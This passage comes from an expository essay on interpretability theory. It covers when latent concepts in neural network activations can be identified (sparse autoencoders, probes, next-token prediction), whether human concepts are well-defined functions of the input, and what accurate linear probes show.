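The Gaussian shape causes the problem here. If each factor were uniform between −√3 and √3, which also gives a variance of 1, the points would fill a square, and the rotation would stand the square on its corner. The largest possible u, √6, would then occur only when both factors are √3, where v must be 0. So u and v would not be independent, and independent component analysis, which looks for independent axes, would reject them. Comon proved in 1994 that this method works for linear mixtures if at most one factor is Gaussian, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) recount in *A Unifying Framework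 for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*.

If the mixing can be nonlinear, the problem returns for every continuous distribution. In the Gaussian case, rotating each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the distribution unchanged but turns the straight axes into spirals. For other distributions, one can stretch each factor into a Gaussian, apply the same rotation, and undo the stretching. The resulting variables are independent and have the original distributions, but each one mixes brightness with size. Deep networks are nonlinear, so proving that a concept can be recovered from them requires assumptions beyond independence.

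### Which changes are harmless

Suppose the activations are φ = g(z), where z is a list of latent factors with distribution Q. The pair (Q, g) is one explanation of the data. The factors are identifiable up to a set of changes if any two permitted explanations that give the same distribution of activations differ only by a change from that set. Three kinds of change usually count as harmless:

- **Relabelling** puts the factors in a different order.
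- **Rescaling** multiplies each factor by its own nonzero constant.
- **One-variable transformations** replace each factor zᵢ with Tᵢ(zᵢ), where Tᵢ is any invertible function.

The 45-degree rotation is not one of these changes, because u depends on both factors. Even with only the harmless changes, someone with labelled examples must still identify the factors, because multiplying by −1 turns truth into falsehood and relabelling leaves open which factor is truth. A one-variable transformation can also lower a linear score. A layer that represents z₁³ instead of a Gaussian z₁ has recovered the factor perfectly in this sense, but a linear fit between the two has an r² of only 0.6.

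Squires and Ravikumar give a general recipe for such proofs, based on the overlap of two sets. The first set contains every change of variables that turns one permitted distribution of concepts into another. The second contains every change that can be offset by switching to another permitted mixing, so that the activations stay the same. If two explanations fit the same data, the change that turns one into the other belongs to both sets, so it is enough to show that the sets share only harmless changes.

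For the ball, linear mixing can absorb any invertible linear map. Requiring independent factors with variance 1 reduces these to rotations and reflections, which include the 45-degree turn. Excluding Gaussian factors leaves only reorderings and changes of sign. (Squires and Ravikumar list only the reorderings, but reversing the sign of a factor also preserves its variance and independence.)

The theorem also covers some noisy mixing, provided that the noise is the same in every permitted explanation. Without this condition, even a single yes-or-no concept is ambiguous. Suppose a neuron is active on half of all inputs. The concept may be present on half of all inputs, with the neuron detecting it every time, or on three quarters, with the neuron detecting it two times out of three. The activations are equally likely under both explanations.

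### Sparse concepts

The same approach applies when a layer with p dimensions stores d > p concepts, which is what people assume when they train sparse autoencoders. Squires and Ravikumar assume that at most s concepts are active at once, that the activations are a weighted sum of the active concepts' directions, and that any 2s concept directions are linearly independent.

This last condition makes the concepts' values recoverable once the directions are known. If two sets of values, each with at most s nonzero entries, gave the same activations, their difference would have at most 2s nonzero entries and would map to zero. Linear independence then forces the difference to be zero.

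The directions are identifiable because any alternative explanation must also be sparse. If at most two of three concepts are active at once, their values lie on the three coordinate planes. A linear change that keeps this arrangement must map planes to planes. It therefore maps the axes, where the planes meet, to axes, so it can only relabel and rescale the concepts.

The proof requires every combination of up to s concepts to occur with positive probability. This is a strong requirement, because 100 concepts give about 75 million ways to choose five, and many human concepts exclude each other. For example, no chess position is both checkmate and stalemate. The proof also applies to the full distribution of activations, not to a finite sample.

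Related theorems vary these conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) doesn't assume that the number of features is known. It identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data, provided their directions are nearly orthogonal, each data point contains few of them, and there are at least as many data points as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be recovered fully and uniquely in the extreme case where almost no input has more than one active feature.

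### Finding which factor is which concept

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, use a few labels to attach human concepts to factors that another method has already recovered. They want to prevent concept leakage, where a learned concept carries information that doesn't belong to it. A model trained on photographs from Switzerland, for instance, might associate cows with mountains and fail elsewhere. Their argument has three steps:

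1. The human concepts C₁, …, C_d are the latent factors, in some order and after a one-variable transformation of each. The factors may influence one another.
2. A learned representation M₁, …, M_d also recovers the factors up to order and one-variable transformations.
3. Each concept is therefore a function of exactly one learned variable, Cᵢ = Tᵢ(M_π(i)), where π is an unknown pairing. Labels are needed only to find π and the functions Tᵢ.

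The second step is to assume that the representation comes from causal representation learning. These methods use additional information, such as the order of events or records of actions, to avoid ambiguities like the rotation.

To find the pairing, Fokkema and colleagues expand each learned variable into p features, such as the pieces of a flexible curve. They then fit each concept to the features of all the variables at once with a method called Group Lasso, which minimizes

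(1/n)‖Cᵢ − Φβ‖² + λ√p Σⱼ ‖βʲ‖.

Here Cᵢ lists the concept's n labels, Φ is the table of features, and βʲ is the vector of weights on the features of variable j. The penalty acts on the length of each βʲ, so it removes whole variables, whereas the L1 penalty in the chess probes pushed single weights to zero. The variable with the longest βʲ is the match. If two concepts match the same variable, a final step selects the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total length.

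The theorem makes these further assumptions:

- Each label is a weighted sum of the right variable's features plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
- Within each group, the features have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
- For some a > 1, corresponding features of two different variables have a correlation of at most 1/(14a) in size. For any other two features from different variables, the limit is 1/(14ap).

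Choose an acceptable probability of failure δ and set λ = 4λ₀, where

λ₀ = (2σ/√n) · √(1 + √(8 ln(d/δ)/p) + 8 ln(d/δ)/p).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ/d, every estimated group of weights lies within cλ√p of the true group, where c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)). If the true group for the right variable is longer than 2cλ√p, the method picks that variable, because its estimated group is longer than cλ√p and the estimated groups for the wrong variables, whose true weights are zero, are at most that long. The whole pairing is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

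If the learned variables are nearly uncorrelated and the concept's signal is strong enough compared with the noise, a finite number of labels almost certainly gives the right pairing. Suppose the functions are linear, a is 2, and the signal has ten times the standard deviation of the noise. For a 95% chance of pairing ten variables correctly, the formula gives about 2,500 labels. For 1,000 variables it gives about 4,500, because the number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

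Since a must exceed 1, corresponding features must have correlations below 1/14, or about 0.07, which is a severe limit. Allowing correlations close to this limit requires more labels, because the number of labels grows with c². At a = 2 the limit is 0.036 and c is about 4.4, while at a = 1.1 the limit is 0.065 and c is about 35. The limit applies to correlations in the labelled sample, so even independent variables can exceed it by chance. With ten independent variables and 1,000 labels, about one of the 45 pairs would exceed 0.07.

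### Experiments beyond the assumptions

Fokkema and colleagues tested the method well outside these limits. In simulations with 60 variables, they raised the correlation between variables as high as 0.99, and the method still made few errors when correlations were quite high. They then applied it to representations from four existing methods. DMS-VAE, iVAE and TCVAE learned from synthetic time series with ten factors, while iVAE and CITRIS-VAE learned from rendered images of objects that vary in position, rotation, colour and lighting. For all but TCVAE, these are the results of the linear version:

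| Data and representation | Wrong pairings, 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | r² with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Time series, iVAE | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.28 |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Images, iVAE | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.48 |

The pairing often needed far fewer labels than the theorem suggests. But a correct pairing doesn't mean that the concept has been recovered. For iVAE on the time series, the pairing was perfect with 10,000 labels, but the matched variables explained only 28% of the variation in the factors. A neural network fitted to each variable raised this only to 31%, so the cause can't just be a one-variable transformation that the linear fit missed. The second step assumes that the representation has already recovered the factors, and here it evidently had not. On the images, neural networks raised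 the r² to 0.65 and 0.74, but took about 100 times as much computing time.

The first step is also restrictive. A general version of the theorem lets a concept depend on a block of learned variables, but each block can belong to only one concept, so "exactly one of c and d" from the toy layer would not qualify alongside c and d.

### Comparing classes

The second step needs a separate theorem, which Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) provide in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*. They use class labels, such as "shark" and "turtle", and assume that each class involves only some of the concepts, instead of assuming a particular formula for how concepts generate the data.

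In their example, sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates the concepts found only in sharks from those found in turtles. It can't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because those concepts always appear together. Separating them would require another class, such as a sleek-bodied animal that doesn't hunt.

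The general condition is called structural diversity. For each concept, there must be one class that involves it and a group of other classes that don't, and this group must between them involve every other concept. The following pattern satisfies it:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | yes | no | no | yes |
| Concept B | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Concept C | yes | no | yes | no |

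Class 3 involves everything except A, class 1 everything except B, and class 4 everything except C. Under this diversity condition and some technical ones, Zheng and colleagues prove that the concepts that depend on the class are all identifiable, up to their order and a one-variable transformation of each. Concepts that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, are identifiable only as a block unless further conditions hold. If diversity fails for some concepts, the pairwise comparisons still give guarantees for others. This is useful because most identifiability theorems guarantee nothing once an assumption fails.

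The other conditions are stronger than they look. The concepts must be independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues give the example of wings and feathers among birds, but size and weight are surely correlated among dogs. Different concept values must also produce different observations, and the fitted model must use no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a set of dog breeds that all bark and have fur would violate structural diversity.

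The method recovered the concepts better on synthetic data built to satisfy the assumptions than on data without the structural conditions. On photographs of clothing, it found factors that look like sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. That is encouraging, but the researchers named those factors by looking at reconstructed images and had no true values to compare them with.

### What next-token prediction guarantees

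Class labels are not available for most concepts in text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask what a language model must represent simply because it predicts the next token well. They suppose that discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a text x and its next token y. A model scores each candidate token by f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is its final representation of the text and g(y) is a fixed vector for the token. The difference between two scores is then the difference between two log-probabilities:

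f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x).

With enough different tokens, there are as many independent equations of this kind as f(x) has dimensions, so the true token probabilities determine f(x). Those probabilities in turn depend on how likely each combination of concepts is, given the text. Liu and colleagues derive

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where c₁, c₂, … are all the possible combinations of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The approximation requires a perfectly trained model. The text and next token must also almost determine the concepts, and certain tokens must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

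This helps explain why linear probes and concept directions work. If two texts differ in only one concept, the difference between their representations approximately depends only on that concept. But the theorem doesn't separate the concepts. With 27 yes-or-no concepts, A compresses about 134 million combinations into a few thousand dimensions. An unknown matrix could also include the 45-degree rotation, so recovery up to a linear map is much weaker than recovery up to relabelling.

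The assumptions are also in tension, because Liu and colleagues want to allow for texts that don't reveal a speaker's intent or tone, but the approximation becomes accurate only when little about the concepts remains hidden.

The test of the theory used pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept, such as gender, for 27 concepts. In Llama-2 and Pythia models, the probe for each concept lined up with the difference in representations for that concept and much less with the others. This is weak support for the theory because both results were likely anyway. The probes were trained on the same pairs, which favors alignment with the matching difference, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, which favors low alignment with the others.

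Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) go further in *Concept Component Analysis* by assuming that the text alone almost determines the concepts. From this they derive a mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts, so for 27 yes-or-no concepts, A has 54 columns instead of 134 million. They try to undo the mixture without labels. They say that this problem has many solutions, so they also assume that few concept values are likely for any given text, and add a sparsity penalty to favor such solutions. They apply the penalty to an approximate exponential of each feature, because a log-probability of 0 means that the concept value is certain, not absent.

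With the method's best settings, its features correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with estimates from supervised probes, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for most sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, its gains over sparse autoencoders were not statistically significant. The theorem justifies the method's linear form, but recovering separate concepts depends on the added sparsity assumption.

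| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, in Squires and Ravikumar | Linear mixing; at most one Gaussian factor | Factors up to order and scale | Unlabelled activations, in unlimited supply |
| Sparse concepts, in Squires and Ravikumar | Linear mixing; at most s active; any 2s directions independent; all combinations occur | Concepts up to order and scale | Unlabelled activations, in unlimited supply |
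| Fokkema and colleagues | Representation already recovers the factors; each concept is one factor; low correlations | Correct pairing, with high probability | Labels for each concept, in a number the theorem gives |
| Zheng and colleagues | Structural diversity; concepts independent within a class | Class-dependent concepts up to order and one-variable transformations | Class labels, in unlimited supply |
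| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Perfect prediction; text and next token almost determine the concepts | Linear mixture of log-probabilities for combinations of concepts | Text |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Perfect prediction; text almost determines the concepts | Linear mixture of log-probabilities for single concepts | Text |

### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

We can check only some of these theorems' assumptions in a large model. Anyone with the model's weights can compute whether its token vectors are varied enough for the theorems on next-token prediction, and the correlations in Fokkema and colleagues' theorem are visible in the data. But nobody can observe whether a fixed list of concepts generated the text, or whether each human concept is on that list.

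Squires and Ravikumar suggest training a sparse autoencoder as usual and then testing whether every set of 2s of its directions is linearly independent. An exact test is computationally infeasible for large dictionaries, though easier tests can sometimes confirm the condition. But the condition is in one sense too easy to satisfy, so confirming it may establish little. Any p random directions in p dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so almost any dictionary would pass as long as 2s is at most p.

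Real activations are noisy, so recovery requires stricter conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of low mutual coherence, which means that no two directions in the dictionary are very similar. A standard bound connects this to the earlier condition. If the largest cosine between two directions is μ, any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is linearly independent. If even one pair has a cosine of 0.5, the bound can guarantee recovery only when one concept is active at a time. Even the best possible arrangement of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions has a μ of at least 0.015, so the bound can guarantee recovery of at most 33 concepts active at once. According to the paper, researchers don't yet understand whether the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn meet such conditions, and even if they do, the usual encoder may be too simple to find the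 right solution.

Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that, in practice, the same sparse autoencoder trained on the same data can learn very different features from different random starting points. Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are right, though, because a method could choose the rotated axes in the ball example every time.

Defenders of the theorems can reply that other methods rely on similar assumptions without stating them. A common way to train a sparse autoencoder is to minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the absolute sizes of the feature values. This is equivalent to finding the most probable feature values if the concepts are independent, each follows a particular sharply peaked distribution, and the noise is Gaussian. Few people who train sparse autoencoders would argue that all of these assumptions hold for language. Contrast-consistent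 search likewise depends on truth being prominent in the activations, since arbitrary features can also satisfy its loss.

The reply is convincing for label-free methods but weaker for labelled probes, because a probe can predict a concept on held-out inputs without any theory of latent factors. Further assumptions are needed only to claim that the probe detects the concept itself rather than a confounder.

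The assumptions may also be false, and Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when no permitted model fits the data exactly, which is probably the normal situation for a large network. The negative results are safer to rely on, because a single example like the rotation can show that a set of assumptions is too weak. Even when its assumptions hold exactly, a positive theorem may be of little help. If brightness and size were only slightly non-Gaussian, they would be identifiable in theory, but telling them from the rotated pair could take more pictures than anyone has.

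## Whether a human concept is one definite function of the input

The recovery theorems depend on assumptions about how the data arose, but all four kinds of search also share a more basic assumption. They treat "this statement is true" or "this position contains a bishop pair" as one function c, with one correct value for every input. That assumption has at least four parts:

1. The input x fixes the value, so nothing outside x could change it.
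2. We know what kind of value it is, such as yes or no, a number, or something with more structure.
3. The labels give that value correctly.
4. The labelled inputs separate the concept from its rivals, which are other functions that a feature might match instead.

A concept written as a program, like the chess concepts of McGrath and colleagues, satisfies the first three parts by construction but can still fail the fourth.

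### Rivals that agree on the sample

Suppose we keep only two of the four sentences in the toy layer, "A whale is a mammal" and "Iron is a gas". The first is true and about an animal, and the second is neither, so c (truth) and d (being about an animal) are equal on both sentences. The two neurons have the values (2, 0) on the first sentence and (0, 0) on the second. A linear probe that fits both labels exactly must have b = 0 and w₁ = ½, but w₂ can be anything, because the difference neuron is 0 on both sentences. With w₂ = ½ the probe computes c, and with w₂ = −½ it computes d. A penalty on large weights favours w₂ = 0, which makes the probe compute the average of c and d, and this average is ½ on both of the omitted sentences.

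As with the house-price probe, more data of the same kind wouldn't help. In general, if two concepts differ on a fraction q of inputs, a random sample of n inputs misses every difference with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37%.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) includes a dataset that mixes texts by people with texts by ChatGPT. A single sparse autoencoder output separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

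The choice of images can also change the label a neuron receives. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labelled the same neurons using two annotated image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Some pairs of labels differed only in wording, such as "sea" and "water", but one neuron was labelled a "pool table" detector using ADE20k and an "airplane" detector using Pascal.

Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, or meaning. *Technical Note*, a paper on the stability of learning algorithms, retells the classic example of defining a person as a "featherless biped", which fits people well but also fits a plucked chicken. A suggestion that goes back at least to Carnap in 1947 is that the intension is the extension in all possible worlds. *Technical Note* therefore measures how similar two concepts are by sampling inputs from possible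 worlds and counting how often the concepts agree. By this measure, c and d agree on 50% of the four sentences and on 100% of the two we kept, so the result depends on which worlds we sample.

Two concepts can differ in meaning even if they agree on every possible input. In ordinary geometry, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles. If we treat concepts as functions of the input, these two are the same concept, and no example can distinguish them. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the values, but a network might compute them from the sides or from the angles, and we couldn't tell which from its match with c.

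In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) argues that this problem affects every method that specifies or recognises concepts through examples. In images we label as planes, a network may only be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz proposes two partial remedies. The first is to look for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses. This works only if the methods don't share a gap in their examples, since a probe and a neuron label based on the same photographs could both pick out the tube instead of the plane. The second is to build synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate concepts such as body parts and textures. This seems more promising because the builder can include cases that distinguish the intended concept from its rivals, though only from rivals that somebody has thought of.

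### Values with more structure than a number

Some concepts have a value for each part of the input. OthelloGPT is a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The state of the board is a list of 64 entries, each black, white or empty, so it has 3⁶⁴ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁰. Researchers avoid working with so many values by looking for a function c(x, j) that gives the state of square j for input x. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) says that the original work used 64 separate nonlinear probes, each of which classified one square.

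Even with one value per square, there was a choice of values. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared two:

| Values for each square | Best linear probe | Best nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty (relative to the player whose turn it is) | 99.6% | not reported |

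Roughly half of the squares are occupied on average over a game. A probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would therefore score about 75%, so the linear probe for black and white had probably learned almost nothing about colour. Let s be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is the current player and −1 otherwise. A disc is "mine" when s·t = 1, which makes ownership an exclusive-or of colour and turn. Colour and ownership describe the same board to anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe worked well only for ownership. Scores per square can also make a probe look better than it is. If its errors were independent, a probe that scored 99.6% per square would get the whole board right only 77% of the time.

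A sentence's syntax assigns values to pairs of words. In a dependency tree, each word except the root is linked to the word it depends on. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) turns the tree into numbers by counting the links on the path between any two words. The companion essay, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Chef" and "was" are one link apart although five words separate them, while "store" and "was" are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart. These distances determine the whole tree except the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

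The structural probe is a matrix B that should satisfy

‖B(φᵢ(x) − φⱼ(x))‖² ≈ d(i, j)

for every pair of words, where φᵢ(x) is the activation list for word i and d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j. Hewitt and Manning choose B to minimize the average error on sentences that people have parsed. To read off a tree, they compute all the distances and connect the words by the set of links with the smallest total length. A second probe of the same kind represents a word's depth in the tree by ‖Bφᵢ(x)‖², which supplies the missing directions.

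The square on the left-hand side makes an exact match possible. One way to get it is to give each link in the tree its own axis and place each word one unit along each axis on its path from the root. For "The mouse moves", this puts "moves" at (0, 0), "mouse" at (1, 0) and "the" at (1, 1). The squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, as in the tree. Unsquared distances can't match the tree once a word has three neighbours, because each pair of neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three points.

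Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for two language models, ELMo and BERT, but not for simpler baselines. It is less clear what concept they had found. Hänni points out that the tree alone doesn't determine the vectors Bφᵢ(x), and suggests treating those vectors as the concept. The search is then only partly supervised, since nobody supplies the vectors as labels. The tree isn't entirely definite either, because some of the annotation schemes linguists use attach a noun to its preposition, while others attach the preposition to the noun.

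Closeness in the syntax tree can also be confused with closeness in the sentence. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, separated the two with sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs come between the subject and its verb. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the link between subject and verb by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the most deeply nested links in ordinary text, the probe did no better than distances between the raw activations. Overall it still beat its baselines by a wide margin, and the predictability of the words made little difference. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found the effect of distance in several models and notes that long distances are hard for people too. Some of the errors may therefore come from the networks, not from a shortcut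 in the probe.

### Days of the week on a circle

Days of the week are a case where the number of dimensions matters. If we number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the next day is one step up except after Sunday, when it is six steps down. On a circle, the next day is always a turn of 360/7, or about 51 degrees. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore fitted a linear probe with two outputs to the target

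circle(α) = [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)],

where α is the number of the day. To limit overfitting, they first reduced the activations to their five main directions of variation.

Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they were independent. The two coordinates of a point on the circle are not independent, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0. They found circles of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar sparse autoencoder directions. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the point on the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

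They also asked whether the circle was continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the angle represents time in general. But the probe was fitted to only seven points, one for each day. A function that returns one of seven days and a function that returns any moment of the week can both match those points, so the fit isn't evidence for one over the other.

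Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the space between the days, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B:

- Clock times did shift the angle in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.
- Moving the activations halfway round to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.
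- When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc between the days.
- In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

This is strong evidence that the concept in this model has seven values, perhaps with a degree of confidence attached, rather than a continuous range. The same may not be true of other circular or curved features. Gupta and colleagues note that days are discrete, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

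### Wrong labels and disputed labels

CoLA is a standard collection of English sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* examined sentences that were labeled grammatical but that a sparse autoencoder output marked as ungrammatical, and found that many were ungrammatical. Three language models then voted on 1,000 sentences and disagreed with 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13%.

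If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the feature's own, a feature with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

A perfect feature would score 87% on CoLA if the native speakers' judgments were right, and 75% if the language models' were. Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a probe can learn them. But not every disagreement is necessarily an error. People and models may draw the line between odd and ungrammatical sentences in different places, and for some sentences there may be no fact about which side they fall on.

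Many everyday concepts have unclear boundaries of this kind. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a category various items were, and they rated robins as much better examples of birds than penguins. These ratings measure typicality, which differs from degree of membership in a graded concept, since a penguin is no less a bird than a robin. Later experiments found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447. A probe fitted to typicality ratings would therefore find a different function from one fitted to membership, and only the second should treat 3 and 447 alike.

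When raters disagree, researchers often average their labels or take the majority's answer. Averaging estimates p(x), the share of raters who would say yes, while a majority vote gives 1 whether p(x) is 0.51 or 0.99. These are different concept functions, and neither necessarily matches any rater's concept. Suppose half the raters of the four toy sentences think they are being asked whether each sentence is true, and the other half think they are being asked whether it is about an animal. The average labels are 1, ½, ½ and 0. Half the sum neuron's activation has an r² of 1 with these averages, but only 0.5 with either group's concept. A reader who sees only the averages could also mistake the two values of ½ for uncertainty, although every rater was certain.

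Averages over a few raters are noisy as well. If p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature that equals p(x) exactly has an expected r² of about 0.33 with the labels of one random rater, 0.71 with the average of five and 0.91 with the average of twenty. A low score on a disputed concept may therefore be due more to the small number of raters than to the network.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes mistaken disagreement between raters from valid disagreement. On objective tasks, a rater who disagrees has probably made a mistake. For subjective tasks, the paper argues that no instructions can define the concept completely without making the task artificial. One of its examples is religious speech. One sentence may mention religion only to state a fact, while another may use religious ideas to express an opinion without openly judging religion.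 Whether a text mentions religion is close to a matter of fact, but whether it counts as religious speech also takes judgement. Toxicity also mixes fact and judgement, as does AlphaZero's "threats" concept, which depends on how much a threat is worth.

One response is to make the rater r part of the question, as with the squares in Othello, and look for a separate function c(x, r) for each rater. That can be expensive, so *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group's perspective. Replacing people with a language model only partly makes the labels more consistent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, in most of the model families it tested, rewording the prompt changed the labels most often on texts that people also found hard to classify.

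### Facts about the world and facts about the data

The remaining part of the assumption is that the input fixes the value. Whether ChatGPT wrote a text is a definite fact, but it isn't a function of the text, because a person could have typed the same words. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this distinction precise. Let ω be a state of the world, such as a room with a robot vacuum cleaner in it. An observation function α turns it into the input x = α(ω), here a camera image. The fact of interest is m(ω), such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a model of that fact if some simple readout g satisfies

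m(ω) = g(φ(α(ω)))

for the states in question, at least approximately. They also require m to be simple or easy for people to interpret, since otherwise one could pick any g and define m to match it.

The equation can hold exactly only if any two states that produce the same input also have the same value of m. The bishop pair meets this condition because a chess position determines whether a player has it, but "White is the stronger player" does not. When the condition fails, a feature can at best give the probability of each value given the input. The truth of a statement is a borderline case, because a statement such as "The shop is open" can be true in the morning and false at night. Its truth is a function of the text only if we also fix the time and place. This is much less of a problem for a statement such as "Iron is a metal".

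Labels can record a different kind of fact from the one researchers mean to study, and the difference is easy to miss. Li and colleagues use the example of a neuron that tracks sentiment in a network trained on Amazon reviews. They say that the fact of interest is the writer's sentiment and that its values are the judgements of human labellers. But labellers see only the review, so they can judge only how it reads. A sarcastic review may read as positive to them although its writer was furious, so a feature could match the labels perfectly and still be wrong about the writer.

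The data can also contain more information about the world than is apparent. Counts of which words occur near each other already give a rough linear model of gender and of which city is the capital of which country. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function of the raw input would give the same values. They also cite a theorem by Takens, which shows that under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the full state of an n-dimensional system that changes step by step. A short series of readings can thus contain a fact that no single reading does, before any network has processed it.

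### When a stipulated function is enough

A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by stipulating the function. For example, "toxic" could mean "at least three of these five raters said yes". The search would then concern only that function, which is enough for several purposes.

A stipulated function is most clearly enough for monitoring. A company that has decided which requests to block needs a probe that reproduces its decisions, even if other people would block different requests. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a merely correlated feature may be enough if the correlation also holds on the inputs where the probe will be used. A stipulated function is also enough for comparing layers or stages of training. By the formula for wrong labels, random errors shrink every difference in accuracy by the same factor, 1 − 2e, so they don't change which layer has the higher accuracy,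 although a small difference takes more test data to detect. Made-up functions are also useful for testing interpretability methods, as in *FIND*.

Stipulating a definition is not enough to support the claim that a network represents truth or toxicity as people understand them. That claim also depends on rival definitions and on the cases that the stipulation settled simply by choosing an answer. A stipulation also gives little help with unlabeled cases. Someone who defines truth by a list of checked statements has not specified the function's value on unchecked statements, where a truth probe would be most useful.

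## Whether an accurate linear probe shows a linear representation

If a linear probe matches the chosen concept function on held-out inputs, many researchers would conclude that the network represents the concept as a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The supporting evidence it lists includes linear probes for the Othello board and for the latitude and longitude of places. In much of the other work, researchers assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools.

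Critics reply that a linear probe can read many concepts from a layer with enough varied features, even if the network is untrained. Both sides can accept the same probe scores, but they disagree about what to compare them with.

### Information and ease of reading

Let C be the concept's value, X the input and φ(X) the activations. The mutual information I(C; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about C. The data processing inequality states that, for any function φ,

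I(C; φ(X)) ≤ I(C; X).

This formally states the earlier point that no layer can carry more information about an input than the input does. If different inputs always produce different activations, the two sides are equal. The toy layer therefore holds a full bit of information about "exactly one of c and d", although no linear probe can decode it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this argument to language models. An accurate probe can't reveal that a sentence's activations contain information about syntax, only that the information is easy to read.

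They trained deep nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either the language model BERT or fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In English, the labels had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Probes left 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and 0.39 with the fixed vectors, so the context that BERT adds removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six of the languages, probes did slightly worse with BERT than with the fixed vectors. This would be impossible with perfect probes, which could identify the word from BERT's activations and look up its vector. So even the most powerful probes the researchers could build were partly measuring how hard the information was to extract from limited data.

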